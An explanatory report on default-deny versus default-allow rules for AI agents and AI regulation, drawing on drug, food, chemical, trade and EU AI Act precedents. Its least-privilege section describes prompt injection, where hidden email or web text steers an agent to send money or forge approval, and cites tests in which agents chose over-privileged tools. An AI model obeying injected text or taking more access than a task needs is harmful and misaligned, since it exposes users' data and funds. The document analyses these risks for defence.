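# Allowlists and denylists for AI: evidence from food, drug, chemical and trade regulation

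## How allowlists and denylists work

An allowlist permits a person or program to do only what is on the list, while a denylist permits everything except what is on it. Computer administrators use both to control which programs may run and which network addresses a machine may reach, and lawmakers use both to control which substances may go into food and which markets foreign companies may enter. Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence now face the same choice. It is most pressing for agents, which are AI systems that use tools to do things such as run commands, browse the web or send messages.

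### One agent under two rule sets

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can work under either kind of list. For an allowlist, a developer might permit `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, and `git commit`, which records a change on the developer's own machine, and then turn on a setting called dontAsk. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the software then refuses every other action that would normally need a person's approval. For a denylist, the developer might forbid `git push`, which sends code to a shared server, and turn on bypassPermissions, a setting in which almost everything runs unless a rule forbids it.

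| Command | Allowlist version | Denylist version |
|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | Runs, because it is on the list | Runs, because it is not on the list |
| `git push` | Refused, because it is not on the list | Refused, because it is on the list |
| `pip install requests` | Refused, because it is not on the list | Runs, because it is not on the list |

The two rule sets treat tests and pushes the same way but differ on `pip install requests`, which downloads a library of other people's code. This command is an unlisted item, meaning an action, use, substance or service that is not on any list. Default-deny blocks unlisted items, and default-allow lets them through. A sample settings file in UT Austin's course slides, *Permissions and sandboxing*, sets the default on a separate line, with the comment "what happens with no matching rule".

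Both settings have exceptions to their default rule. Under dontAsk, the agent can still run a built-in set of read-only commands, such as listing the files in a folder. Under bypassPermissions, which allows actions by default, a few actions still trigger a refusal or a permission prompt. Anthropic also tells developers to use bypassPermissions only on isolated machines where the agent cannot cause damage.

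Allowlists and denylists can both make two kinds of error. A wrongful block stops something harmless, as when an agent cannot install an ordinary library and its work stalls. A wrongful permit lets something harmful through, as when the agent installs a library that contains an attacker's code. A forgotten entry causes a wrongful block on an allowlist and a wrongful permit on a denylist. Security engineers say that an allowlist "fails closed", a term used in Portland State University's *Access Control and Authorization*.

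A third possible outcome is a permission prompt, which is a request that a person approve one of an agent's actions before it runs. In Claude Code, the prompt shows the command and a short description of it, and the person can approve it once, approve it and turn off prompts for similar commands, or refuse it. The second option usually adds a rule to the allowlist, so the list grows from the developer's own decisions. Another AI model can also review the action instead of a person.

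### What a list for AI can contain

A list for AI can cover actions, uses, skills, whole models or users. That choice determines who can check an entry and when.

Actions are the easiest to check because each one passes through ordinary software before it takes effect. When the model inside Claude Code tries to run `git push`, the program around the model compares the command with the rules. Anthropic explains that written instructions to the model can change what it attempts, but not what the program allows.

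A use is the purpose that an action serves. A hospital might permit a chatbot for drafting discharge letters and forbid it for diagnosis. In both cases the model reads a patient's notes and writes a few paragraphs, so software that sees only the text often cannot tell the permitted use from the forbidden one. The hospital therefore has to rely partly on contracts, training and audits.

A skill, which AI researchers usually call a capability, is something a model can do, whether or not anyone lets it. A developer who leaves virology papers out of the training data is trying to put one skill on a denylist. There is no single event that a program could stop and inspect, so the developer can only test the finished model and try to infer what it has learned.

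A list can also include whole models. On the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Anthropic lets Claude Code approve its own routine actions only on certain named models. With any other model, the session starts by asking a person for approval. Some entries cover a named version "or later", so they admit models that did not exist when Anthropic wrote the list.

Finally, a list can name users. A company might allow only customers whose identity it has checked to use a model that is good at finding security holes. A single request may have to pass several of these lists, covering the user, the model, the intended use and the requested action.

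### Counterparts in food, drug, chemical and trade law

Regulators call an allowlist a positive list and a denylist a negative list, and they have used both for far longer than AI developers have.

- Food additives: Article 4 of the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1333/2008* (2008) lets companies sell and use only the additives on an official list.
- Medicines: in most countries a company may not sell a new medicine until an authority has found it acceptable, a rule called premarket approval.
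- Industrial chemicals: for four decades after 1976, an American manufacturer gave the government notice of a new chemical and could generally go ahead unless officials stepped in.
- Services trade: trade agreements list either the service sectors, such as banking or telecoms, that a country opens to foreign companies or the ones it keeps closed.

Allowlists and denylists vary a good deal in form. An entry on the European additives list names the additive and specifies which foods may contain it and the conditions of its use. If a manufacturer significantly changes the production method, or changes the particle size, the law treats the result as a different additive, which needs a new entry or a new specification. A list of AI models would need a comparable test for when a retrained model is no longer the approved one.

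What a list covers depends on its exemptions as well as its entries. The United States has required premarket approval for food additives since 1958, but the legal definition of a food additive excludes any substance that qualified experts generally recognise as safe for its intended use, so these substances don't need approval (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023, *Out of balance*). Regulators creating a new list also have to decide what to do about substances already in use. Putting them all on the permitted list without review is called grandfathering. The European Union came close to this in 2008, when it moved existing additives onto its new list after a review that expressly excluded any new risk assessment. It left the safety re-evaluation for a later programme.

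In trade, "positive list" has a weaker meaning, which can mislead readers who know the term from computer security. Under the main treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services, each member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) picks the sectors in which it makes commitments to foreign suppliers. *How to Design Trade Agreements in Services* (Adlung and Mamdouh, 2013) calls this approach bottom-up. A top-down agreement uses a negative list, so a country commits every sector it does not specifically exclude.

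A country that leaves a sector off its positive list has therefore made no promise to open that market, but the omission does not ban foreign suppliers. According to a WTO paper on investment, the treaty's duty to treat all member countries alike applies wherever a member admits foreign suppliers, whether or not it has listed the sector. Members had listed an average of about 50 of roughly 160 service sectors (WTO, 2015), but the other 110 are not necessarily closed.

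The European Union uses negative lists in its trade agreements with Canada and Japan and positive lists in those with Korea, Singapore and Vietnam, according to the European Commission's *Positive and negative listing*. *Preferential frontiers in services trade governance* reports that negative-list agreements now outnumber positive-list ones, although larger economies have lately moved away from a strict choice between the two. Trade agreements are poor evidence about how much useful activity default-deny blocks, because leaving a sector off a positive list does not block anything by itself. They are better evidence about what happens to services that nobody had thought of when negotiators wrote the list.

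### What to do with an unlisted item

A simple calculation shows when default-deny is the better rule. Let p be the probability that an unlisted item is harmful. Let H be the loss if it is harmful and goes through, and let B be the benefit if it is harmless and goes through. Allowing the item is then worth, on average,

(1 − p)B − pH.

Denying it is worth 0, because nothing happens. Denial is better when pH is larger than (1 − p)B, which rearranges to

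p > B / (B + H).

The formula comes from medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer worked out how sure a doctor should be of a diagnosis before starting treatment. In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues restate their rule: the doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. The two rules are the same if "the patient is sick" is replaced with "the item is harmless". The threshold falls as B grows relative to H. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, whereas they want near certainty before giving chemotherapy.

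Suppose that installing an unlisted library saves a developer $5 of time if the library is harmless and costs $10,000 in repairs if it is malicious, and that one such library in a thousand is malicious. The threshold is 5/10,005, or about 0.0005. The probability that the library is malicious, 0.001, is about twice that, so the gate should deny the installation. On average, allowing it would save $4.995 and cost $10, a net loss of about $5.

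Under this verdict, the gate would wrongly block 999 out of a thousand such requests in order to stop one malicious installation. The verdict is also sensitive to the estimates. If the damage were $1,000 instead of $10,000, the threshold would rise to about 0.005 and the gate should allow the installation. It should also allow the installation if only one library in ten thousand were malicious. People who agree on the formula can still disagree about the default because they estimate p and H differently, and nobody has good figures for either for new AI systems.

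A third option is to have a person review each item, at a cost of c per item. If the reviewer always tells harmful items from harmless ones, review is worth (1 − p)B − c, because only the harmless items go through. It is better than denying when c is below (1 − p)B, and better than allowing when c is below pH. In the example those limits are $4.995 and $10, so a perfect review that costs less than $4.995 is the best of the three options. If a developer's time costs $60 an hour, $4.995 buys just under five minutes of review.

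If review is perfect and costs $1 per item, with the same B and H, it is the best option whenever p is between 0.0001 and 0.8. The gate should allow the item when p is lower and deny it when p is higher. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes the same structure for software assistants. His test system, LookOut, read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was in between, and opened the calendar without asking when it was high. Users could set the two thresholds.

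Real reviewers make mistakes. Suppose the reviewer never blocks a harmless library but misses half of the malicious ones. The missed ones cost 0.001 × 0.5 × $10,000, or $5 per request, slightly more than the $4.995 of benefit. Review is then worse than denying every request without review, even if the review itself costs nothing. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* covers a similar problem in medicine, where a doctor can order a test before deciding whether to treat, but the test is sometimes wrong. The test's error rates change both the threshold for ordering it and the threshold for treating without it.

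The calculation also leaves out delay. An approval that arrives a week late may be worth much less than B, and each request in a queue adds to the wait for those behind it.

Using a single value of p also ignores differences among unlisted items. Suppose that 990 of a thousand requests are certainly harmless and the other ten each carry a 10% chance of harm. The average is still 0.001, and a gate that cannot distinguish between them should still deny them all, for a total value of 0. A gate that could recognise the 990 harmless requests would let them through and gain $4,950. This is the main reason to put work into a list. Each good entry takes an item whose risk somebody understands out of the pool of items that the default has to treat alike.

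The probability that an unlisted item is harmful and the loss if it is may also rise together. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the classic medical formula assumes the two are independent and does not apply when they are not. When an attacker studies a denylist and picks a command it misses, that command is both more likely to be harmful and more damaging if it is.

### Three views and what divides them

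People who would all accept this arithmetic still hold three different views about AI. Some would forbid whatever nobody has approved, and accept wrongful blocks as the price. Others would allow whatever nobody has prohibited, and deal with harms as they appear. Others again would keep both lists short and leave the large remainder to case-by-case judgement, by a person or by another model. Much of their disagreement is about facts, and it comes down to these questions:

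- Can anyone write down in advance the actions that a useful agent will need?
- Can a developer list a skill in the way that an administrator lists a command?
- How much useful activity have approval requirements stopped in other fields, and how much harm have they prevented?
- What happens to things that did not exist when somebody wrote the list?
- How easily can people or agents get round each kind of list, for instance by substitution, which means replacing a forbidden item with a similar one that the list does not name?
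- Can reviewers keep up, or do they build a backlog of applications still undecided after the deadline for deciding them?
- Should a whole AI model need premarket approval, as a medicine does?

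## The case for forbidding whatever has not been approved

People who would forbid whatever nobody has approved draw on two traditions, computer security and drug regulation. Security engineers argue mainly about how soon somebody notices a mistake and how much damage it does. Lawyers and campaigners who look to drug regulation argue about evidence and who should have to produce it.

### Mistakes that users report

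*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the standard statement of the security argument. One of its eight design principles, "fail-safe defaults", amounts to default-deny. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965. They expected the designers of any large system to overlook some of what it contains, and they wanted the default to cover those oversights. People soon detect a mistake in a rule that grants permission, because it tends to refuse someone who should get in, whereas a mistake in a rule that excludes people tends to let someone in and "may go unnoticed in normal use", because ordinary users do not try routes they have no reason to use.

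Suppose that a team's programming agents install libraries 20 times a day and that, as in the earlier example, a blocked installation costs $5 and a malicious one costs $10,000. If the administrator leaves a harmless library that everyone needs off an allowlist, the team loses at most $100 on the first day and reports the problem that evening. If the administrator instead uses a denylist that misses malicious libraries accounting for one installation in a thousand, the first malicious installation happens after about 50 working days on average. Until then the administrator has no sign of the gap, and may discover it only after the team has lost $10,000.

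Marcus Ranum, who wrote a firewall product in 1994, also argued against denylists in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005). His top two are "default permit" and "enumerating badness", or trying to list everything harmful. Ranum regularly used about 15 programs and had another 20 or 30 installed. A typical antivirus package then recognised more than 75,000 viruses, and industry analysts counted between 200 and 700 new threats a month. A list of his good programs would have been far shorter, and allowing only those programs to run would also have stopped viruses that nobody had yet described.

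Ranum had tried this on a bank's website. His client wanted a device in front of the site to divert known attacks. Ranum persuaded the client to let through only requests that matched a complete list of correctly formed addresses and to divert everything else, and he reports that the site held up well. IT executives often objected to him that a large company's network is too complicated for anyone to list every program it relies on. He replies that an executive who has no idea what the company's technology is doing cannot plan its capacity or security. His reply is convincing for a website with a fixed set of addresses, but less convincing for an AI agent that writes new commands for every task, if nobody can say beforehand which ones it will need.

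The argument about mistakes also depends on what refused users do. They may complain to somebody who can fix the list, or they may switch the control off. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) want developers to apply Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principles to agents, but they concede that people tend to avoid or disable burdensome security controls. They reply that one of those principles is "psychological acceptability", meaning that a control should not make legitimate work much harder. Their proposed system, AgentSandbox, revises its rules for sharing a user's data according to how earlier tasks turned out. When a request for data looks unjustified, the agent can ask the user for a reason, so the task does not have to end in a refusal.

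Complaints also correct an allowlist in only one direction. People complain when an entry is missing, but a surplus entry draws no more complaints than a gap in a denylist. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites findings that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-sharing site GitHub had more permissions than they needed, and that the accounts in one vendor's analysis of cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. An administrator who adds entries when people complain, and never removes any, will eventually have an allowlist that forbids very little. Default-deny therefore needs somebody to remove surplus entries, or permissions that expire when a task ends.

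### Who has to prove what

In drug regulation, the default also determines who bears the burden of proof. An American company that wants to market a new drug must first show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective. Under default-allow, patients or officials would have to show that the drug was harmful, while the company would hold most of the evidence. The company also earns the revenue, so it has the means and a motive to pay for the tests.

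According to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), American regulators usually act on AI after it has caused harm, often because a journalist, an outside researcher or a whistleblower has exposed it. Officials then have to work out which part of a system caused the harm, when several companies may have supplied the parts. Large technology firms can treat the fines as a budget item. By contrast, the FDA has the most power before a drug goes on sale, because the company earns nothing from the drug until the agency approves it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) recommends a similar system of approval before sale for foundation models, the general-purpose AI models on which other companies build products, so that developers would carry the burden of proof.

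The default matters even when the law already requires an application. *Dangerous Times* (Kapczynski 2018) recounts that American law once treated a drug as approved after sixty days if the FDA raised no objection. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept refusing to approve thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. An overworked or timid reviewer could have let the drug through by doing nothing. Reformers wanted to end automatic approval, arguing that the country could not rely on the heroism of individual reviewers.

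Supporters of putting the burden on companies acknowledge several drawbacks. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that expensive requirements could reduce the number of AI developers and favour the largest. It also warns that a regulator in a new field depends on expertise held mostly by the industry. According to the AI Now Institute, companies pay fees that fund the FDA's reviews, and the agency must regularly submit its budgets to them. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes independent auditors, lighter requirements for small companies, and regulators with enough money and legal power to examine the safety evidence themselves. These measures would take years to put in place, and until then the regulator would rely heavily on the companies it is supposed to judge.

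### Evidence that nobody would otherwise collect

Kapczynski, a law professor at Yale, argues that the FDA's main job is to get information about drugs produced and checked, and that protecting patients from their own choices poorly explains its powers. Clinical trials can take years and cost many millions of dollars. A company with a patent has a reason to pay to produce favourable results, because only that company can sell the drug, but it also has strong reasons to avoid or hide unfavourable ones. A competitor that paid to expose a bad drug would share the benefit with every other competitor. Lawsuits do not solve the problem, because injured patients have to prove harm, and they have little evidence if the company never looked for it. A ban on marketing untested drugs gives the company a reason to test for harm.

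Published research can be a poor substitute for what a regulator sees. FDA reviewers judged 38 of 74 registered antidepressant trials (51%) to be positive. In the journals, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive. Kapczynski also describes how reviewers from Cochrane, a non-profit group that pools trial results, spent four years getting the full data on the flu drug Tamiflu and then reversed their earlier, largely favourable finding. They recommended more research but, unlike the FDA, had no way to press the company to do it.

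The AI Now Institute applies this reasoning to AI, where companies also disclose little about how their products work. If developers had to show how often an agent leaks private data before they could sell it, they would have to measure the leaks.

Approval studies can still miss a serious harm, as Kapczynski's own example of the painkiller Vioxx shows. Scientists at its maker, Merck, suspected early on that it might damage the heart, yet Merck designed none of its approval studies to measure that risk. The drug was on the market from 1999 to 2004, by which time nearly 30,000 people had brought claims over heart problems. Kapczynski replies that the key evidence emerged when Merck sought approval for a further use of the drug and had to run new studies. That supports the claim that approval requirements produce knowledge, but the knowledge came after the original approval had put the drug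 on sale.

The same weakness could be worse in AI. The AI Now Institute accepts that a system can work well in controlled conditions and fail in the real world, and that nobody knows all the ways people will use a general-purpose model. It therefore thinks drug-style approval fits specific applications best. For instance, a trial can test whether a hospital's diagnostic tool serves its stated purpose.

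### Harm that cannot be undone

Default-allow is cheap when people can repair the damage afterwards. The cost rule captures this through H, the loss if a harmful item goes through. Let D be the full damage and r the fraction that somebody can later repair. Then H = (1 − r)D, and denial is better when

p > B / (B + (1 − r)D).

In the library example, B is $5 and D is $10,000. If backups can undo 99% of the damage, H is only $100 and the threshold is 5/105, or about 0.048, so the gate should allow an installation with a one-in-a-thousand risk. If the malicious library sends customers' passwords to a stranger, backups do not help. Then r is 0, H is the full $10,000, and the gate should refuse, as in the original example. The longer the harm goes unnoticed, the smaller r usually becomes.

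Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, build a similar distinction into software that selects which tools an agent can see. Read-only tools get a risk score of 0, tools that make reversible changes, such as moving a file, get 1, and tools that send, delete, share or pay get 4. The software multiplies the sum of a route's risk scores by a weight, λ, set by the operator, adds the number of steps, and selects the route with the lowest total. With λ at 2, a single deletion totals 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 and two read-only steps total 2, so the software selects the read-only route if both reach the goal. With λ at 0, it would select the deletion because only the number of steps would count.

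Iyer and Babu chose the score of 4 so that one irreversible step would count as worse than two reversible ones, not to estimate damage. A $10 payment and a $10 million payment therefore get the same score, even though their values of H in the cost rule would differ greatly.

Refusal can also do permanent harm, which raises B. Critics of drug approval point out that diseases kill patients too. The FDA partly addresses this with a programme that lets seriously ill people ask for unapproved drugs. According to Kapczynski, the agency allowed 99% of nearly 5,800 requests between 2012 and 2015 and typically answered emergency requests for single patients within hours. Because companies could not advertise the drugs to these patients, they still needed to complete their trials. An exception like this keeps the default in place for sellers but spares some of the people whom waiting would harm most.

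### Least privilege for AI agents

Most recent work on default-deny for agents starts from least privilege, another of the 1975 principles. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also helps against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. For example, a hidden instruction to send money will fail if the agent has no means of sending it.

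Agents do not reliably limit themselves to the privileges they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios. Six of them chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases.

The hard part is knowing which permissions a job needs. The developer of a phone app can list them in advance because the app has a fixed purpose. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with an agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The only things the agent needs to do on the site are open that issue's page and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions should change. The system could wipe the agent's memory and work out new permissions from the new request, which is secure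 but loses useful information. If it keeps the memory, text that an attacker planted on the page could influence the new permissions.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how well software can predict which permissions a task needs. The dataset has 600 tasks from six departments of an invented company, each labelled with the permissions it needs out of a possible 15. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the exposure, weighted by risk. Adding a small language model that read each task and predicted its permissions raised the figure to 84.4%. That figure includes permissions the model should not have removed, and 21 of the 100 test tasks lost at least one they needed.

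Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for real use. A model should withhold a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks, and its average precision, the share of granted permissions that were needed, should be at least 0.90. Neither the small model nor Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, met both conditions at any setting. In the main comparison, Haiku withheld a necessary permission in 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42%. The small model's rates were 21% and 23%.

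These results weaken the 1975 argument that mistakes in a permission system tend to end in refusal. When a model writes the allowlist for each task, it can grant too much about as often as too little, and users will complain only about the refusals. Attackers can also look for its mistakes. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if any gate that relies on a language model correctly denies 99% of forbidden requests, attackers can exploit the other 1%.

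Iyer and Babu try to avoid the problem by requiring evidence that an attacker cannot forge. An agent asked to summarise an email cannot see the tool for sending one. The tool appears only when the goal requires it and a trusted step, such as the user confirming the recipient, has authorised it. In their tests this stopped the injected attempts to use dangerous tools, and the agents still completed tasks that needed those tools. The protection failed when text from an email could itself record that the user had given approval. The method also does not prevent misuse of a tool after the user has authorised it, or combinations of steps that are dangerous together but harmless alone.

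Other difficulties come from the way agents work over time. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. It could produce the report by processing the records on the company's own machine or by sending them to an outside service. Permission to read the records does not include permission to disclose them, but the user granting access may not know which route the assistant will take. A queued message may also go out after somebody has withdrawn approval for it, so a check made when the agent prepared the message is not enough.

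Researchers have not agreed on how to judge these systems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls for measuring wrongful blocks, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. If attacks prevented were the only measure, a system that refused every request would get a perfect score.

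## The case for allowing whatever has not been prohibited

Supporters of default-allow put the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop something. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), Adam Thierer argues that the makers of a new technology generally should not need officials' approval before they release it. He would let an invention go ahead unless somebody makes a compelling case that it will bring serious harm, and have people deal with problems if any develop. Thierer wrote the book at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. It is mostly about drones, driverless cars and connected devices, but critics of AI licensing now use the same arguments.

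Thierer accepts that some precaution may be necessary when a rigorous benefit-cost analysis supports it. In an interview with Jared Meyer, he gave a drug with dangerous side effects as an example of a compelling case.

### Learning by trying

Thierer mainly argues that people learn what a technology is good for, and how to make it safe, largely by using it. Requiring proof of safety first therefore prevents much of the experience that could provide that proof. In Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, he points out that planes, trains and cars were risky at first and their makers improved them by learning from failures. He also expects users to adapt through new habits, social norms and technical fixes.

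The earlier cost rule leaves out what a company can learn from a trial, because it treats each decision as final. Suppose a new use of AI would earn a company $1,000 a month if it is harmless and cost it $50,000 a month if it is harmful. If the company learns nothing from running it, it should refuse the use whenever the probability of harm is above 1,000/51,000, or about 2%. Now suppose a one-month trial shows whether the use is harmful. The company stops a harmful use after that month and runs a harmless one for five years in all. It risks $50,000 to gain $60,000, so it should refuse only if the probability of harm is above 60,000/110,000, or about 55%.

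That result depends on how soon somebody notices the harm. If noticing took a year, the possible loss would be $600,000 and the threshold would fall to about 9%. Cars and planes suit Thierer's argument because a crash is obvious and investigators can study it, but a recruitment tool that marks down older applicants could run for years before anyone compared results by age.

### More uses than anyone can name

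A drug company designs and tests a pill for a specific use. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 essay against drug-style approval, argues that AI models are different because they have endless safe and valuable uses, along with some dangerous ones. The essay's examples include reading medical scans, matching patients to clinical trials, detecting fraud and finding security holes.

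An official who had to list the permitted uses of AI would mostly record the ones that came to mind and the ones that companies had paid to apply for. A baker who wants a chatbot to scale up a family recipe for 40 guests is not going to file an application. The official could write broader entries, such as "drafting text", but that would also permit fraudulent emails. Narrow entries would exclude the fraud, but also most of the good uses. This is a strong argument against listing uses, but a weaker one against listing an agent's actions, since an agent may have only a few tools.

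Even drugs acquire new uses. The FDA first approved propranolol, a heart drug, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites expert estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. American doctors may prescribe approved drugs for unapproved uses, which should have reduced the effect of the ten-year wait. A strict allowlist of AI uses would not permit this.

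The essay also contrasts the 10 to 15 years a drug typically takes to get from discovery to registration with the 10 to 15 months that AI models often last. The comparison exaggerates regulatory delay, because the drug figure covers all of development, not just the wait for a decision. But even a six-month review would take up a large part of such a model's useful life.

### Benefits that nobody sees

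Victims and the press can find out who approved something harmful, but when officials block something good, the people it would have helped usually never hear of it. The essay borrows the phrase "invisible graveyard" for patients who die while effective treatments wait for approval. Even honest and competent officials would tend to refuse, because they get blamed for approving harmful things but not for blocking good ones.

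The cost rule shows how far this could distort decisions. Suppose a product is worth $1 million to the public if it is harmless and costs the public $9 million if it is harmful. The public does best if officials refuse the product only when the probability of harm is above 10%. An official who counts all of the harm but only a tenth of the lost benefit will act as if the benefit were $100,000, and will refuse the product when the probability is above about 1.1%. Every such product with a probability of harm between 1.1% and 10% then stays off the market, although the public would gain on average from each.

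Saltzer and Schroeder expected the opposite in computer security, where wrongful refusals are noticed because somebody complains. Both accounts can be right. An employee who cannot open a file knows the file exists and can complain, but nobody complains about a product that a company never developed because approval looked too expensive.

People do sometimes know which products regulators have kept from them. In 1988 more than 1,000 patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters for access to experimental AIDS treatments. In 2013 the agency ordered 23andMe to stop marketing the health information in its $99 genetic test, and customers could see what they had lost. The argument therefore applies best to products that nobody started developing because of the approval requirement. These are also the hardest to count, so its supporters have to compare countries or periods with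 different rules.

### Who gains from a power to approve

An approval requirement also affects who can compete. If an application costs $2 million, a company with ten million customers pays 20 cents per customer, while a start-up with 10,000 pays $200. The essay predicts that large firms would survive the delays and paperwork, while start-ups, university labs and open-source developers would not. The survivors would then have a reason to defend the requirement and influence its tests. Economists call such influence regulatory capture. Thierer complains that taxi commissions across the United States tried to stop Uber and Lyft from offering rides.

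Politicians can also misuse the power to approve models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that an agency that decides when a model is safe enough would probably punish companies the government dislikes. It thinks the danger is greater for AI because models produce text and images that express opinions. It adds that requiring approval for such tools looks like prior restraint, meaning censorship before publication, which the American constitution largely forbids.

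These are predictions, and neither source measures how often approval bodies behave this way. The Cato Institute's main example also shows that a government can misuse its discretion without a formal approval requirement. According to Cato, the White House used export controls in 2026 to force Anthropic's Claude Fable off the market for weeks, under an evaluation scheme that was officially voluntary. Cato considers this in some ways worse than licensing, since a licensing law would at least require officials to publish reasons and hear appeals. Companies can also lobby for a ban on a rival's product, but a denylist makes that harder to hide because somebody has to name the product or practice and defend the ban.

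### Paying for harm afterwards

Default-allow does not have to leave companies free to do damage. If they must compensate the people they harm, they have a reason to be careful without anyone's permission. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, sets out the economics. Let x be the amount a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm an accident causes. Society wants the lowest total of

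x + p(x)h.

Under strict liability, the company pays h for every accident it causes, so it faces the same total and chooses the same level of care. Under the more common negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. If the court sets the standard correctly, the company does best by meeting it.

Suppose a $100,000 test would cut the chance of a company causing a $10 million accident from 3% to 1%. The test would reduce the damages the company expects to pay from $300,000 to $100,000. That saves more than the price of the test, so the company runs it.

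The incentive disappears if the company has only $2 million in assets. Its expected cost, including the test, is then $60,000 if it skips the test and $120,000 if it runs it, so it skips the test. A company that can pay in full also skips the test if victims can trace only one accident in four to it, because its expected cost is then $75,000 without the test and $125,000 with it. Courts could correct for this by multiplying damages by four, but the company would need $40 million to pay them.

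Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four things that should decide between liability and regulation:

- whether companies or officials know more about the risk
- whether companies could pay for the harm in full
- whether victims would sue
- what each system costs to run

Liability costs less to run than regulation because courts act only after harm has occurred, although lawyers and courts use up a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Shavell concludes that liability should be the main control on ordinary accidents, while regulators should directly constrain activities that seriously endanger health or the environment. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), he finds that using both together is generally better than using either alone.

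For AI, this supports allowing a wide range of everyday uses by default. If a tax adviser's chatbot gives a client wrong figures, the client can prove the loss and the firm can probably pay for it. Liability would do much less to deter a developer whose model helped somebody start an epidemic, because no developer could pay for the damage and investigators might never trace it to the model. Shavell mentions minimum asset requirements as one remedy for companies that cannot pay, but these are also a condition that a company must meet before it can operate, even though they concern its finances instead of its product.

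### A prohibition list in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 allows uses of AI by default. Article 5 bans certain practices. Annex III lists uses that the Act calls high-risk, and companies may sell and use AI systems for these purposes if they meet certain conditions.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act originally contained eight bans, in force since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists them, including bans on social scoring, indiscriminate scraping of the internet for facial images, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. An amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. It added bans on AI systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on systems that make child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026 (European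 Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The Commission counts the two additions as one, for a total of nine bans. A separate guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, counts ten and gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of turnover.

Annex III covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Before selling a tool that screens job applications, for example, a company will have to show through a "conformity assessment" that the tool meets requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. For some systems, an independent body must do the assessment. The amending law postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

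Most uses are on neither list. According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, companies can develop and use most AI systems under existing law, without additional obligations. *Risk levels*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives spam filters, product suggestions and computer games as examples. However, AI inside products such as medical devices can be high-risk under a separate annex, chatbots must make clear that they are AI, and developers of general-purpose models have their own duties.

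| Use of AI | Place in the Act | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading employees' emotions at work | Article 5 | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Making nude images of real people without consent | Article 5, added in 2026 | Banned since 2 December 2026 |
| Screening job applications | Annex III | Allowed, with conditions from 2 December 2027 |
| Filtering spam | Neither list | Allowed without additional obligations |

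### Harms that the list leaves out

Critics of denylists object that lawmakers can ban only the harms they already know about. The European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives the objection some support. For its first review of the two lists, the Commission sorted 3,791 incidents recorded in an international database between January 2024 and May 2025, mostly from media coverage, and studied about 30% of them more closely. Among those, it found many cases of sexually explicit fakes of real people, including children, and concluded that none of the eight bans covered the systems that made them.

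The new bans closed that gap 22 months after the original ones took effect. Only new legislation can change Article 5. The Commission can add uses to Annex III by itself, but only if they fall within the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. The Commission also found that most self-help chatbots, which offer emotional support without being medical devices, fit none of the listed uses. It decided to monitor them and collect evidence before proposing any change.

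Supporters of default-allow reply that an AI denylist is never the only law. Thierer prefers to enforce existing legal rules, especially the common law, before writing new ones. The Commission's figures partly support this, since almost half of the incidents either fell outside the Act's scope or came under other European laws that dealt with them adequately. However, that half includes military uses, so not every victim in this group had a remedy. Supporters can add that people who write an allowlist know no more about the future than people who write a denylist, and would delay every harmless use while they learned.

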